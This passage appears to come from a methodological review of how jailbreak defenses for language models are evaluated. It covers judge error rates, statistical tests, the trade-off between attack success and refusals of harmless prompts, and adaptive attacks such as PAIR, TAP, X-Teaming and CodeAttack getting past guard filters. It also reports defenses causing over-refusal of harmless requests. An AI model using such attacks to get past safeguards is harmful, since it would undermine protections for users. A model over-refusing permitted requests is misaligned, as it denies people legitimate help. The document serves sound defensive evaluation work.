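The definition of harm is harder to hold constant across studies than the number of tries. Luo and Han found that plain requests from JailbreakBench still sometimes worked on newer models, and they suspect that some of the goals no longer break the developers' updated policies. They treated every goal as one the model should reject. That makes comparisons within their study consistent, but it also gives a defense credit for refusing requests that the model's developer may now allow. A study that removed those goals would measure a different quantity, even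 with the same models and attacks.

### Judges that shrink or reverse a difference

Accurate measurement depends heavily on the judge. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 examples, 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless ones from XSTest, and found that the judges' errors differed.

| Judge | Agreement | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
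| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The last two are effectively tied, since their agreement differs by one answer out of 300. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public and the model won't change without notice.

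Agreement alone is a poor guide to how a judge will affect a comparison. If m is the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and f the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

measured ASR = (1 − m) × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR).

If a judge's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f are the same for two defenses, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f. A true gap of 10 points would measure about 8 points with Llama-3-70B as the judge but only 3 with Llama Guard, which misses three-fifths of the harmful answers. The defenses would still rank in the right order on average, but random variation in a small sample can easily hide a 3-point gap.

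Rankings can reverse when the judge makes different mistakes on different defenses. Suppose a filter lets through harmful answers to 12 percent of attacks and replaces all other answers with a fixed refusal, which the judge never mistakes for harm. A reminder lets through harmful answers to only 8 percent, but its other answers are hedged explanations, which the judge wrongly flags as harmful at its usual rate. If the judge has Llama-3-70B's error rates, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 11.3 percent for the filter and 18.2 percent for the reminder, so the reminder ranks well below the filter even though it is safer.

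Studies disagree about which judge is best. GPT-4 beat HarmBench's judge by 12 points in Chao and colleagues' test, but in Luo and Han's test, HarmBench's judge led by less than a point on undefended models and by about 5 points on defended ones. The results differ partly because Chao and colleagues included harmless XSTest prompts, on which HarmBench's judge raised many false alarms, while Luo and Han sampled answers to attacks. The two teams also gave GPT-4 different judging instructions. A researcher therefore has to check a judge on the kinds of answers that the defenses under test produce.

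JailbreakBench also bars submitted attacks and defenses from using its own judge. If the same model served as both filter and judge, it would miss the same harmful answers in both roles and score the defense's failures as successes.

### What 50 goals can show

A small test can also mislead when the judge makes no mistakes. In the agent study, the rewriting attack PAIR succeeded on 3 of 50 goals with Self-Reminder, or 6 percent. A standard 95 percent interval for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

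[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of goals and z is 1.96. With p = 0.06 and n = 50, it runs from about 2 to 16 percent. The same attack succeeded on four goals with SafeProbing and five with self-evaluation, so these results don't separate the three defenses. If each defense had faced a different set of 50 goals, a rival would have needed at least 11 successes, or 22 percent, to differ from 3 by the usual 5 percent standard of significance.

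Averaging over all nine attacks reduces the uncertainty, but by less than the total of 450 attempts suggests. If the attempts were independent, Self-Reminder's 6.4 percent would have an interval of about 4.5 to 9.1 percent. However, the attempts reuse the same 50 goals, and a goal that one attack achieves may be easy for the others too. The true interval is probably wider, though not nearly wide enough to cast doubt on the fall from 34 percent.

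Comparing defenses on the same goals has an advantage that most studies don't use. Goals that succeed against both defenses, or against neither, can't help to tell them apart, so McNemar's test looks only at the goals on which the outcomes differ. Suppose attacks succeed on 30 of 100 goals with one defense and 20 with another. Treated as separate samples, these rates could easily differ by chance (p is about 0.1). But if 12 goals succeeded only against the first defense and 2 only against the second, the paired test gives

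p = 2 × [C(14,0) + C(14,1) + C(14,2)] / 2¹⁴ = 0.013,

where C(14,k) counts the ways of choosing k of the 14 goals. The data are the same, but the evidence is much stronger. Researchers can only run this test if they keep the result for each goal, and readers can only repeat it if those results are public.

### Equal tests for safety and usefulness

Researchers often test whether a safety gain could be due to chance but report the loss of usefulness as a percentage with no such test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the same paired test to both in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026). They studied models that accept images as well as text, using 100 harmful goals and 11 attacks that disguise a request, for instance as code or as text in an image. A goal counted as broken if any attack worked. They measured usefulness on 600 harmless inputs based on OR-Bench's harder prompts.

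The defense has two components. The "amplifier" has the target model transcribe any image and restate the request in plain words, and a guard model then checks the restatement. "Re-screening" has the guard also check the original text or the transcription. The team tested each component with five guards on two target models, for ten comparisons per component.

If nothing had any effect, twenty comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce one false positive on average. The team therefore required p to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, for both safety and usefulness. Re-screening passed this test for its safety gain in eight of ten comparisons. It also passed in eight of ten for the extra refusals it caused, the most consistent loss of usefulness from any component. The amplifier passed in none of the ten for safety.

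How much re-screening reduced usefulness depended on the guard. With WildGuard on one target model, re-screening lowered attack success from 68 to 43 percent and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 62 to 83 percent. With Llama Guard 3, it lowered attack success from 78 to 49 percent and raised those refusals only from 33 to 36 percent. A large gain in safety therefore doesn't always bring a large loss of usefulness, though an attack success rate of 49 percent is still far from safe.

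The equal treatment is limited because the usefulness tests had six times as many prompts as the safety tests had goals, so they could detect smaller effects. The paper also gives conflicting counts of how many of the ten comparisons for the amplifier's loss of usefulness passed, two in one place and six in another. If six is correct, the amplifier had a fairly well-established loss of usefulness and no established benefit on this set of attacks.

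As with SmoothLLM, the result depends on one attack. When Zhang and colleagues removed CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code, the amplifier's safety gain was statistically significant in nine of ten comparisons instead of none. For re-screening, the number of significant gains fell from eight to two. The amplifier had made CodeAttack more successful while weakening most of the other attacks, and re-screening corrected that problem. A significance test can show that a difference on the chosen attacks is unlikely to be chance, but not whether those were the right attacks to include.

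Results can also depend on whether a study averages success rates across attacks or measures how often at least one attack works. The average success rate of the 11 attacks was only about a quarter of the rate at which at least one succeeded, because different attacks broke different goals. With another defense, a stronger setting lowered the average from 23.5 to 22 percent but raised the any-attack rate from 81 to 83 percent. Those changes are small enough to be noise, but they show how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

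Repeating the experiment shows noise that a formula leaves out. When the team ran the whole grid twice more, individual attack success rates changed by up to 10 points, although nearly every comparison they relied on kept the same direction. Rewording the amplifier's instructions changed one rate by 17 points. When defenses on a leaderboard differ by only 2 or 3 points after one run, their order therefore depends partly on chance.

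### What changes when attackers adapt

Chao and colleagues note that static tests give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. If a fixed set of prompts succeeds 60 percent of the time, the defense is weak against at least that attacker, whatever later tests find, but if the prompts succeed 5 percent of the time, the rate for an attacker who knows the defense could be 6 percent or 90. Static tests also can't rank defenses by their worst case, because a defense with a 5 percent rate may do worse than one with a 20 percent rate once attackers adapt to both.

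Adaptive attacks have broken many defenses that looked strong when first published. It is harder to say whether adaptive testing also changes how families of defenses rank against each other, because few studies run adaptive attacks against more than one family.

The order among filters seems fairly stable. Of Wang and colleagues' nine attacks, three (TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming) revise their prompts while running, and six use prompts prepared beforehand. These are the average results for each group on Llama-3 for some of the better filters.

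| Filter | Six prepared attacks | Three attacks that revise prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 51.0% |
| GuardReasoner, output | 3.7% | 35.0% |
| GuardReasoner, input | 4.2% | 32.0% |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.3% | 35.7% |
| WildGuard, input | 5.0% | 33.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 6.5% | 36.0% |

GuardReasoner ranks first in both columns, but it removes a much smaller share of the successful attacks in the second. X-Teaming accounts for most of the successful attacks that remain. These filters differ by only a few points. An operator could still use the static results to choose among them but would badly overestimate the protection they provide.

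The ranking of prompts and filters is less stable. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the guard model did far better than the safety prompt against the automated search, but the prompt did better against the rewriting attack. Both attacks adapted to the defense, so knowing that an attack is adaptive isn't enough to predict which type of defense will do better. The search also made far more attempts, which may have hurt the safety prompt more because each attempt has some chance of getting past it.

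Some adaptive attacks become weaker as they get better at avoiding detection. Zhang and colleagues built three attacks against their own defense and found that the versions best able to avoid re-screening were weak even against an undefended model, but that an attacker who received feedback succeeded 5.4 times as often as one who didn't. Researchers who test their own defense have to give the attacker both feedback and enough time to use it.

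The largest gap in the evidence is still on fine-tuning. SafeUnlearn's low attack success rates were measured on fixed prompts, and R2D2 protected much less well against rewriting attacks than against the kind used in its training. None of the comparisons here tests prompted, filtered and fine-tuned versions of the same model against equally persistent adaptive attackers, which could settle how the three families of defense rank.
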